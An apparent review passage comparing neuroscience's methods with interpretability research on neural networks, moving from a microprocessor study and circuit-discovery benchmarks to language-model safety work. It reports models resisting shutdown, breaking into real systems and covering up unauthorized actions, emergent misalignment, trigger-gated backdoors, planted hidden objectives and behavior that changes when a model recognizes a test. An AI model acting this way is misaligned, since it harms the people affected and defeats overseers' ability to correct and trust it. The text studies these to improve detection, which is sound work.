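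Jonas and Kording treated the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's behaviors. They simulated ten seconds of each, starting when the game loaded, with nobody playing.

Engineers have a good account of how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next. If the instruction is to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores on the chip, the decoder switches on an arithmetic unit. This unit contains adders made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscience's methods would lead toward this account.

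### What each method returned

The first method was an algorithm that sorts cells into types by their connections. Applied to the chip's wiring, it found several groups of transistors around the registers. Some groups had real roles, such as holding a value between ticks of the chip's clock. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not show how the chip processes instructions.

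They then tried lesions, disabling one transistor at a time by forcing it permanently on and checking whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| **No game fails** | 1,565 |
| **One game fails** | 186 |
| **Two games fail** | 200 |
| **All three games fail** | 1,560 |

The chip has no "Donkey Kong transistors", although a localizer might give some of the 186 that name. If a fault stops an adder from carrying a 1 from one binary place to the next, sums that need no carry there still come out right. If only Donkey Kong needs that carry before it shows its first picture, only Donkey Kong fails, even though the adder does nothing special for that game.

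The researchers then treated each switch from off to on as a spike, and compared a transistor's firing rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors had neat tuning curves, much like those of visual neurons. Jonas and Kording knew that the five they showed had no direct role in brightness. The curves probably arose because both brightness and the transistors' activity changed between stages of the game.

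Pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that treated transistors as independent was very poor at predicting the joint activity of 64 of them. Physiologists have found the same in groups of neurons. Averaging the activity in each region, as a scanner or a large electrode does, produced rhythms surprisingly like those of a brain, but they were byproducts of the computation and revealed little about it.

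They also tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict activity in another, a common way of looking for influence between brain areas. The test correctly showed that the decoder affects the registers. But in Pitfall it failed to detect that the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, also affects the registers, and in Donkey Kong it falsely linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.

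Finally, Jonas and Kording used dimensionality reduction to summarize the activity of all the transistors as a mixture of six signals, and compared these with 25 signals that engineers know the chip uses. Two of the six followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The chip does use these signals, but mainly to coordinate its work, and they show little of what it is computing. Jonas and Kording had chosen six signals because that number gave the most interpretable results, so the choice did not handicap the method.

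Jonas and Kording had plenty of data, since the simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes per second. Their methods mostly related single transistors, or averages of many, to one another or to the game. But the chip's parts do general jobs, such as adding and storing, that different games use in different ways. Engineers describe the chip as parts made up of smaller parts, and none of the methods looked for that structure. Jonas and Kording thought the most obvious help would have been a better theory, because if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one.

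### Whether the test was fair

A small team designed the 6502 in a few years, while brains evolved. A neuron also has far more inputs than a transistor. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether they form a hierarchy like the chip's. If the modules don't form such a hierarchy, neuroscientists may be looking for a different kind of account from the one that explains the chip.

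Jonas and Kording accept that a chip differs from a brain, but argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has one kind of component, no noise and few modules, and an experimenter can do anything to it. They concede that tuning curves may be more informative in brains, whose areas seem more specialized.

Krakauer and colleagues cite the study to support their case for studying behavior first, but they also criticize it. They define behavior as what an animal does to survive in its native habitat, so ten seconds of a game with no player doesn't count. They think even recording a whole game with a player would not have helped, because the researchers weren't testing a hypothesis about the task. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study how the figures move, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and only then ask how the chip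 makes this happen.

This is good advice, but it would reveal less about the chip than they suggest. The rules of Donkey Kong are in the game's program, and the same chip runs all three games, so studying the play would mostly reveal the program. It would also suggest that the machine has to add up scores and compare positions, which would at least give the engineer something to look for. (Jonas and Kording had a practical reason for leaving out the player, since their simulator was too slow for real play.)

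The two sides agree on more than the criticism suggests. Jonas and Kording say that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. The experiments on monkeys watching moving dots support this, because the same methods worked well on a task that isolated one judgment. The chip study is therefore strong evidence against applying these methods without a theory of the task, and weaker evidence against the methods themselves.

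### Networks with a built-in algorithm

Interpretability researchers can build a network that runs an algorithm of their choice, and then test whether a method finds it. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. One of their programs reports, at each letter, what share of the letters so far are x:

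| Letter | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Is it an x?** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Share of x so far** | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In the compiled network, a layer of ordinary units computes the middle row. An attention head then computes the bottom row by averaging the middle row over the letters so far. Each row has its own dimension in the network's activity, so anyone can see where each step happens.

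Compiled networks differ from trained ones in that most of their weights are zero and they have no superposition. For *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues therefore trained more realistic networks to run known algorithms. In training, they used the swaps that Geiger and colleagues had introduced as a test. They assigned each step of an algorithm to a part of the network, made the same swap in the algorithm and the network, and adjusted the network's weights until the two outputs agreed.

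This training has a loophole, because parts with no assigned step can still affect the output. Suppose the algorithm is 3*x* + 2, and the assigned part computes it correctly. One unassigned part adds *x* and another subtracts *x*, so they normally cancel. With *x* = 1, the output is 5. But if a researcher replaces the adding part's activity with its activity from a run with *x* = 5, the output becomes 5 + 5 − 1 = 9. Gupta and colleagues closed the loophole by also swapping the activity of unassigned parts during training and penalizing any change in the output.

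Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench, a set of 86 small transformers with built-in circuits and weights much like those of ordinary trained networks. When they set parts outside a circuit to zero instead of swapping their activity, the output sometimes changed. They concede that the built-in circuits may not fully describe how the networks work, although many researchers consider setting parts to zero an unreliable test.

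They used 16 of the networks to compare five methods of finding circuits. One method, ACDC, searches for a circuit automatically, connection by connection. It clearly beat a version of another method, subnetwork probing, although the two had looked about equally good when researchers judged them against circuits that people had found by hand. ACDC did about as well as EAP-IG, which estimates each connection's effect from how much the score changes when the network's activity changes slightly.

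### The latest scores

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), Tan, Maynard and colleagues tested these methods and two new ones on 16 networks, 15 of them from InterpBench. Most methods rank a network's connections by how likely they are to belong to the circuit. The main score is the chance that a random connection from the circuit ranks above a random one outside it. The best methods had a median score of about 0.95.

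This score can be nearly perfect even when most of the top-ranked connections are false, because false connections greatly outnumber true ones. For example, a network might have 262 connections, of which 15 belong to the circuit. If 12 of the 247 false connections rank above all the true ones, the score is still 0.95, but only three of the top 15 connections are true.

Tan and colleagues therefore also let each method keep no more connections than the true circuit has. ACDC had the highest median precision, at 71% (the share of the connections it kept that were correct). Plain EAP, a simpler version of EAP-IG, had the highest median recall, at 59% (the share of the true circuit it found). So even in these small networks, the methods typically miss a large part of the true circuit.

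A circuit can also preserve a network's behavior without being the one that researchers built in. One version of subnetwork probing preserved behavior better than one of Tan and colleagues' own methods (0.86 to 0.82), but was worse at recovering the true connections (0.35 to 0.49). This is a problem for research on language models, where there is no known true circuit to check against. When researchers report that a circuit keeps 87% of a model's preference for "Mary", they are measuring how well it preserves behavior.

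*CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for this research, reports that changing what researchers put in place of the removed parts can even reverse the ranking of methods. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that a version of EAP-IG did best on average on a later benchmark, MIB.

Gupta and colleagues regard InterpBench as a minimum test, because a method that fails on such small networks can't be trusted on large ones. That is mostly right, but a method can also fail because of how researchers made the networks. Plain EAP did poorly in Gupta and colleagues' comparison, possibly because the unusual training made the signals it relies on very small, but it had the highest median recall in Tan and colleagues' comparison.

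Success on these networks is weaker evidence, because it shows only that a method can locate one algorithm in a tiny network that does nothing else. The networks are also a selected group. Tan and colleagues tried to add 30 programs to the benchmark, but 21 produced networks that failed to reproduce the program's behavior. Full-size language models with planted objectives are more like the systems people want to understand.

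The scores also measure only whether a method finds the right connections. A method could find every connection in the network that tracks the share of x and still not reveal what the network calculates. The equivalent for the 6502 would be circling the adder on a photograph of the chip without knowing that it adds.

### How brains and networks differ

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) stress that researchers can record every weight and activation in an artificial network, both during and after training, and that they know the rule that adjusts the weights. They conclude that the main obstacle to understanding these networks is complexity rather than opacity. The chip study supports this conclusion, because Jonas and Kording had nearly the same access to the chip and it was not enough to explain how the chip worked.

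Still, this access gives researchers a great advantage over those who study brains. They can repeat a run exactly, change a single unit, and copy the whole network. Ferrier could injure a monkey's motor cortex only once, but a researcher can damage a thousand copies of a network in different ways and compare each with the intact original.

Researchers also know the training objective, while Marr had to infer what problem vision solves. But they can't always infer the algorithm from the objective. The Clock and Pizza networks, for example, learned the same task with different algorithms. A language model is usually first trained to predict the next word, which explains why it might learn to add but not how it adds 36 and 59.

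Other differences make networks harder to understand than the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied. One is size, since Llama 3.3 70B has 70 billion weights, or about 20 million for every transistor in the chip.

Companies also replace their models often. Biologists could still use the 1986 map of the worm decades later because the worm had hardly changed, but a detailed account of a language model may be out of date before anyone finishes it, and its findings may not carry over to the next model. It is therefore more useful to develop methods and general principles than a complete account of any one model. Tan and colleagues made a start on this by training one of their methods on circuits from some networks and applying it to others.

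A language model also has no obvious natural habitat. Krakauer and colleagues note that rodents flee from a hawk diving toward them but ignore similar-sized birds flying straight over. An experimenter who didn't know this might test the rodents with the wrong stimulus. A language model's natural habitat could be the text it was trained on, its conversations with users or its work as an agent, and these call for different behavior. A sentence about Mary and John may not be typical of what a model does, just as a game nobody is playing isn't typical of what a games console does.

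The best substitute may be a sample of what people ask a model to do. Even then, researchers would need to check that the model treats a test like real use. Krakauer and colleagues give an example from young zebrafish, whose eyes turn inward when they hunt and at no other time. Experimenters can tell from a fish's eyes whether it mistakes an image on a screen for prey. A similar sign inside a language model would be very useful.

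### Why finding a circuit can be hard

Even with perfect access, some questions may take too long to answer. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Removing each possible pair in turn would take 10,296 experiments, and removing each set of three would take 487,344. Trying sets of every size would take about 2 × 10⁴³ experiments.

A better method might not need to try them all. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether such methods can exist for networks made of layers of ordinary units. Its main case is the sufficient circuit, a set of units that gives the same output as the whole network when a researcher removes everything else.

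Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a sufficient circuit of limited size is NP-complete, even for a single input. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every large case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If they are right, no fast method can guarantee to come within a fixed number of units of the smallest circuit either. Finding one circuit that works for every possible input is harder still. The researchers obtained similar results for finding a small set of units whose removal changes the output.

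Some questions are easy to answer. A researcher can find grandmother cells by checking each unit and keeping those that respond strongly to every picture of the grandmother and weakly to all other pictures. A researcher can also easily find a sufficient circuit that contains at least one essential unit by removing units one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back.

The circuit found this way may be a poor explanation. Suppose a network gives the right answer if unit A is on, or if B and C are both on, and unit D does nothing. All four units are on, and removing A makes no difference. Removing B then changes the answer, so B is put back. The resulting circuit contains B, C and D, although A alone would have been enough and D is useless.

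Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC is good at finding circuits of this kind. That would explain why it sometimes gives interesting results and why the circuits that such methods find often contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

The proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks may have structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. But they show that researchers can translate some of the single-input problems into a standard logic problem that existing programs often handle well in practice. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated methods with provable guarantees. Researchers also may not need the smallest circuit, if a somewhat larger one gives a correct account. The proofs are a good reason to doubt claims that a fast method has found the smallest circuit, but it still makes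 sense to look for circuits.

Brains present the same difficulty. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) proved that understanding cognition from its circuits would remain computationally hard even without the practical obstacles that researchers face.

### What access removes and what it leaves

Research using each kind of evidence from the brain stalled partly because researchers could not observe or change enough of the brain. In artificial networks they can observe and change everything, which helps show which obstacles have other causes.

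| Kind of evidence | Obstacles that full access removes | Obstacles that remain |
|---|---|---|
| **Damage** | Imprecise injuries, side effects of surgery, relearning | Other parts compensate at once, and there are too many combinations to test |
| **Single cells** | Few cells and few pictures | Deciding what counts as one job |
| **Theory of the task** | Being unable to test a proposed algorithm directly | Thinking of the right algorithm, when several can do the task |
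| **Recording and stimulation** | Noisy trials, currents that spread to other cells | An artificial change may not show what a part normally does |
| **Imaging and decoding** | Blurred signals from thousands of cells | Activity can contain information that the system doesn't use |
| **Wiring diagrams** | Unknown strengths and signs, chemical signals | A complete description is too long to understand |

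Access to a system's workings helps settle some disputes more than others. Exact ablation would have settled much of the argument between Ferrier and Goltz, but it does not settle what an attention head does when other heads make up for its loss.

The dispute about single cells should benefit most, because much of it was about how a cell would respond to pictures that nobody had tested.

Being able to check a system's workings also helps with theories of the task, but mainly after someone has proposed one. Nanda's team could test the Clock algorithm directly, but first they had to recognize that the network was using trigonometry.

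## Behavioral and internal evidence combined in language models

A researcher with full access to a network still has to decide what to look for and when an explanation is good enough. Several groups have borrowed advice on this from neuroscience. One way to judge that advice is to look at language model studies that used both behavioral and internal evidence, and check which kind led researchers to their question and which kind they used to answer it.

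### Proposals to import neuroscience's lessons

Vilas and colleagues use research on speech to show why finding the right part of a system is not enough to explain what that part does. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits speech depends on, but they understood each circuit's role much better after someone proposed the steps that speech processing requires.

They recommend four levels of explanation. Three are close to Marr's. The fourth, between the algorithm and the hardware, lists the basic operations from which the system builds its algorithms. Their example is how a model completes "The capital of France is". At the top level, the task is to take a subject and a relation and supply whatever makes the fact true. One possible algorithm looks up words associated with the subject and words associated with the relation, adds the scores, and picks the highest:

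| | Paris | London | euro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Boost from "France"** | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| **Boost from "capital"** | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The full version adds a third lookup that uses the subject and relation together. In each lookup, one vector detects a pattern, such as "France", and a paired vector adds the associated information. Attention layers and layers of ordinary units can both do this, so both are candidates for implementing the lookups.

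An algorithm described in this much detail also lets researchers predict errors. If "Australia" boosts Sydney much more than Canberra, the first lookup could outweigh the second, and the model would answer Sydney. Vilas and colleagues want researchers to derive such predictions and then test them severely, with methods that would probably reveal if the proposed mechanism were absent. The predictions should also differ from those for an untrained model or a rival mechanism.

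He and colleagues keep Marr's three levels, collect methods from neuroscience for each, and apply the levels to deception. At the top level, researchers define what lying means for a model and find out when the model does it. At the middle level, they study how the model represents the truth and an intention to deceive, and how it combines them. At the bottom level, they identify which parts of the model do this. He and colleagues found that most research had concentrated on the bottom level and that the top level, perhaps the most important, was relatively unexplored. Williams and colleagues, who criticized the contrast between behavioral and mechanistic approaches, want philosophers to help with concepts such as representation and deception.

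Hu and colleagues don't give any level priority. They propose five principles, and add that the choice of measurement affects all of them:

1. Treat the object of study, such as a unit, a direction or a circuit, as a hypothesis that may be wrong.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the network uses.
3. Distinguish showing that a part matters from knowing what it does.
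4. Work out how the parts' roles depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions and models, then reconsider the original choice of object.

The fifth principle, the most distinctive, is supported by evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay much the same during training and in larger models even when different components carry it out. A researcher who had treated particular attention heads as the explanation would think the algorithm had changed.

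The main disagreement is about where to start. Chris Olah has defended studying a network's smallest parts without a prior theory and building upward. Vilas and colleagues reply that this approach also relies on assumptions, and that unstated ones are harder to check. They think neuroscience learned to work from the top and the bottom at once, and they don't want everyone to start at the top either.

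This advice is sensible, but it is so broad that almost any successful study could support it. The studies themselves are more informative.

### Predicting errors from the training task

Researchers made some of the best predictions about language models from a theory of their training task, without examining the models' internals. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word of internet text should be better at tasks that are common in such text and at producing answers that are likely strings of text. This should hold even for tasks with exactly one right answer, where likelihood ought to be irrelevant.

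They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 11 tasks, including the shift ciphers mentioned earlier. GPT-4 decoded messages correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely sequence of words. It was also much better at decoding a shift of 13, which people often use online, than a shift of 12, although the two are equally hard in principle.

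Bayes' rule gives a simple picture of why this might happen:

*P*(answer | prompt) ∝ *P*(prompt | answer) × *P*(answer)

Suppose the model's decoding is unreliable, so the coded letters favor the correct but unusual word over a common one by only four to one. If the common word is ten times as likely in ordinary text, the combined odds are 4 to 10 and the model gives the wrong word. If both words were equally common, the odds would stay at 4 to 1 and it would give the right one. The same reasoning explains why models could decode text in such ciphers but had trouble encoding it. Decoding produces an ordinary sentence, while encoding produces a string of letters that almost never occurs.

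Behavioral tests can also reveal something about the algorithm. In 2024 Akshara Prabhakar and colleagues had models decode shift ciphers, writing out their work letter by letter. If a model counts through the alphabet and gets each step right 98% of the time, it should decode a letter correctly 94% of the time for a shift of three and 78% for a shift of 12. But a shift of 23 in one direction is the same as a shift of three in the other, so accuracy should recover for large shifts if the model can count both ways. It did recover, with an extra peak at a shift of 13, which suggests that the models had partly memorized that cipher. Likelihood still mattered too, since changing only how likely the answer was moved GPT-4's accuracy from 26% to 70%.

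Companies had trained these models mainly to predict text. In 2024, McCoy's group repeated the tests on OpenAI's o1, which the company had also trained to reason at length before answering. o1 did far better than the earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it wrote more reasoning when the answer was unlikely. One would expect this remaining weakness if the original training still influenced the model.

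The 2023 scores are a poor guide to current systems, because a model that can write and run a short program can decode any shift cipher exactly. The theory now makes its clearest predictions about what a model does without running code.

This research used behavioral experiments to answer a question that came from a theory. Someone who had only traced how the model decoded one sentence correctly would have had little reason to expect it to fail on a less likely one. But none of these experiments shows where in the network the preference for likely text enters the calculation, or whether one could remove it without damaging anything else.

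### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training GPT-4o to write insecure code unexpectedly made it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. They had trained it on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. On eight selected questions, the resulting model gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. Betley's team called this effect emergent misalignment.

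Further behavioral experiments narrowed down the cause. The misalignment did not appear when the training examples contained the same insecure code but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The model had apparently learned from what the examples implied about the assistant, not just from the flaws in the code.

Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for this inside the model a few months later. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activity before and after training it on bad advice, and tested the directions that had changed most. In ordinary text, the most important one, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was active mainly on quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering the original model toward it produced misaligned answers, and steering a misaligned model away from it reduced them. A few hundred examples of good behavior were enough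 to retrain the model.

Steering alone can't confirm that the name is right, but the behavioral control had already pointed to the same explanation, so the two kinds of evidence support each other. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues added a stronger test with an open Qwen model. They found a direction for misalignment in one trained version and removed it from others, including some trained on different bad data, which eliminated most of the misalignment in those versions too.

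The internal measurement was also more sensitive when Wang's team mixed a little incorrect material into the training data. The toxic persona feature became more active before their behavioral test detected any misalignment.

Researchers came to this question by observing behavior, and it is hard to see how anyone would have reached it by studying only the model's internals. A researcher examining a model trained on insecure code would have looked for features related to code. Without the internal work, however, a persona would have remained just one plausible explanation for the results of the behavioral controls. Each approach can also miss a hidden problem. Betley's team trained some models to be misaligned only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen nothing wrong. The toxic persona feature might also have been inactive without the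 trigger.

### An explanation that did not match the mechanism

Lindsey and colleagues traced two parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. When they asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the 1 instead. People usually explain addition by carrying, and the model could have learned to give that explanation from text without any access to its own method.

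People do something similar. In an experiment from 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favored the pair on the far right, but they said they chose it for its quality and denied that position had influenced them. Psychologists could discover this by rearranging the stockings because they had guessed that position might matter.

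In the addition example, behavior alone was misleading because the model's explanation was consistent with its correct answer. Comparing the explanation with the internal evidence revealed that the model had not added the numbers the way it said it had. Without the explanation, finding the two paths would have shown how the model does arithmetic, but not whether to trust what models say about themselves.

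In another example, which matters more in practice, the team asked the same model for five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and mentioned that the user had already worked out the answer as 4. The model couldn't calculate this cosine, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied by five to get 4. The trace showed that it had arrived at 0.8 by working backward from the user's answer.

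A behavioral experiment could have caught this more quickly than tracing the model, by changing the number the user suggested and checking whether the "calculation" changed with it. The trace also showed how the suggestion had its effect, though only for one prompt. Tracing is therefore more useful for explaining a known kind of dishonest reasoning than for measuring how common it is.

### Searching for a planted objective

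These studies don't show how much internal evidence helps people find a problem they don't already know about. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic designed a test of this in 2025. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, even when this made the answers worse for users. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of these programs, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also began to exploit biases it hadn't been trained to exploit, which suggested that it had learned a general objective rather than a list of habits.

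Four teams that did not know the objective then tried to find it. The three with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

The three successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data. Some of their success came from searching the data, where the invented documents described the biases openly, so it can't all be credited to internal evidence. Marks's group also found a behavioral method that worked well, which was to have the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model had learned to hide its objective when it wrote as the assistant, but it could reveal the objective when it wrote as the user.

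Later tests used AI agents as the auditors, because researchers can run them many times. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an agent with several tools, including interpretability tools, found the planted objective in 13% of its attempts under realistic conditions. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. Even the combined method misses the objective more than half the time, so finding nothing doesn't establish that a model has no such objective.

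*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) compared methods on models trained to use a secret fact while denying that they knew it. The best results generally came from writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue. Examining the model's internals also helped the auditor, but usually less. *AuditBench* (2026) extended the comparison to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the auditing agent. The agent did best with tools that generated varied prompts for the model, while tools for examining the model's internals helped only in some cases. Models trained on documents about the hidden behavior were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it, so the test by Marks's group may have been easy.

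A newer internal tool has done better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation *h* into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the error small:

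*error* = |*h* − *reconstruction*(*description*(*h*))|²

If an activation contains the information that the user is a doctor, a description that includes this should make the activation easier to reconstruct. Agents with this description tool outperformed the baselines on an automated auditing test, and could succeed without seeing the audited model's training data. The first audit did not separate the benefit of seeing training data from the benefit of access to the internals. This result does, and it shows that access to the internals can be enough for an audit to succeed.

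The descriptions need checking, however, because nothing in the training directly rewards them for being true or readable. A description could contain a false detail that hardly affects the reconstruction, and an auditor could not tell from reading it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main findings with other methods, including changes to the prompt.

The audits don't show that internal tools are always better than conversation. The results depend on how the model acquired the hidden behavior, what else the auditor can see, and how well the auditor can use a tool. Audits of real models are also harder to score, because nobody has a list of the model's hidden behaviors.

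### When a model recognizes a test

Behavioral tests assume that a model acts during the test as it would elsewhere. Monkeys may also behave oddly in a laboratory, but they can't read the instructions and work out which answer the experimenter wants. Researchers call it evaluation awareness when a language model represents its situation as a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues had models judge whether records of conversations and tasks came from tests or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an 83% chance of rating a random test as more test-like than a random real case, compared with 92% for people.

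A small calculation shows how much this can weaken the evidence. Suppose a model misbehaves in 8% of situations of a certain kind, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes a share *q* of the tests, the rate that testers observe is

*observed rate* = 0.08 × (1 − *q*)

Suppose a model misbehaves 8% of the time when it doesn't recognize that it is being tested, and never when it does. If it never recognizes a test, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in 100 tests is about one in 4,000, so a clean result is good evidence that the model's true rate is below 8%. If it recognizes 95% of tests, the observed rate falls to 0.4% and all 100 tests will come out clean about 67% of the time, so the same result is almost no evidence of a lower true rate.

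When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the model's rate of misalignment on existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, according to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. But the model was also much better than earlier ones at recognizing when it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

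In this case, behavior raised the suspicion, because the model sometimes said it thought it was being tested. But a tester who relied on such remarks would miss cases where the model thought this without saying so. The intervention showed that the clean test result depended partly on something inside the model that had little to do with good values.

The 8% isn't the rate at which the model would misbehave in real use, because the tests are artificial and subtracting the vector only partly removed the awareness. The vector may also have other effects, and disturbing the model's activity might itself cause misbehavior. DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty.

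Tim Hua and colleagues (2025) planted a behavior in a model by training it to add type hints, which are optional notes in Python code, only when it recognized a test. They then built a steering vector from the model as it was before this training. Steering with this vector made the trained model write code as if it were in real use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. General disruption is a less likely explanation here, because type hints have no moral content and the researchers knew why the model was using them. The same method could still fail on a model that learned to recognize tests in some other way.

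During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that the model recognized tests without saying so. Their written descriptions of its internal activity included cases in which it apparently did, which no one could have counted by reading its output. The measurement is most useful for finding flaws in the tests. If a model seems to recognize most of the scenarios in a test, the company learns little from a good score, and someone should write better scenarios.

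Mistaking a real environment for a simulated one can be more dangerous than the reverse. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) notes that investigations like these often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The records of a model's actions would look much the same whether it missed the evidence or saw it and went ahead anyway.

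### Why two laboratories changed course

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Its leader, Neel Nanda, had earlier produced one of the best examples of full reverse engineering when he worked out how a small network does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. The team now practices what it calls pragmatic interpretability, choosing problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and judging its methods by whether they help solve them.

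One reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which the team had spent much of 2024 working on. They had measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders could reconstruct a model's activity with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how small the remaining error had to be before they could claim to understand the model. The researchers learned more when they tried to use the method. They had predicted, for example, that classifiers built from a few interpretable features would stay more accurate on unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be mostly false.

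They also listed self-repair as an obstacle, because it makes ablation results hard to interpret. Another is that models increasingly work as agents, in long sequences of steps that involve chance, outside tools and their own earlier output. Explaining a single pass through the network covers only a small part of such behavior.

The team now gives each project a proxy task, a measurable problem that stands in for the real aim. Examples include finding a planted goal and predicting which change to a prompt will stop a behavior. Researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering. They can still explore out of curiosity, but the team aims to stop after two weeks and look for a task that could validate their findings. The team admits that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model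 writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on the proxy task but miss every lie the model tells without writing that.

The team's study of shutdown illustrates the approach. Other researchers had reported that some models interfered with a script that was about to shut them down before they finished a task, which looked like self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda read Gemini's reasoning in this situation and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added a sentence saying that allowing the shutdown came first, Gemini stopped interfering. Behavioral evidence was enough to answer the question, and searching for a self-preservation circuit would probably have wasted time.

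In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the steering of Sonnet 4.5 as the main example because a simple method had worked better than complicated ones and had required only a partial understanding of the model. The interviewer Robert Wiblin summarizes Nanda's view more bluntly, saying that the most ambitious version of interpretability is probably dead.

Anthropic's team moved in the same direction a year later. It had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey writes that the team's priorities shifted substantially during 2026 toward work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behavior, while continuing some basic research on how models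 think and generalize.

Lindsey's stated reasons are mostly that the work is needed. Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and Anthropic has to be able to explain such cases. Behavioral monitoring may also be becoming less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of a model's thinking happens only in its activations, monitoring it will require reading them.

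This is a better argument for internal evidence than most audit results are. In audits from 2025 and 2026, conversation and clever prompts often did as well as internal tools, but they work by getting the model to write something revealing, and they may not work as well on future models.

### The case for full reverse engineering

The two teams did not represent the whole field. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Reverse engineering* estimated that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people worked full time on reverse engineering in 2025, while *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated 30 to 60 for pragmatic interpretability. DeepMind's team calls ambitious reverse engineering one bet among several and doesn't want everyone to stop working on it.

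The main argument for continuing is that partial methods work only if someone already suspects the right thing. Lindsey's team could subtract evaluation awareness because the team already suspected it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives the example of jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions. People can now discover a jailbreak only by trying it, but if they could see what dangerous knowledge is inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. Individual probes and steering vectors can be useful, but a collection of them can't offer this.

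In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that planning science around its expected payoff steers people away from the most important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton, for example, could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics before inventing it. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. They can both be right, because breakthroughs can be rare and still matter most. It is harder to decide how many researchers should take the risk of pursuing one when AI is advancing this fast.

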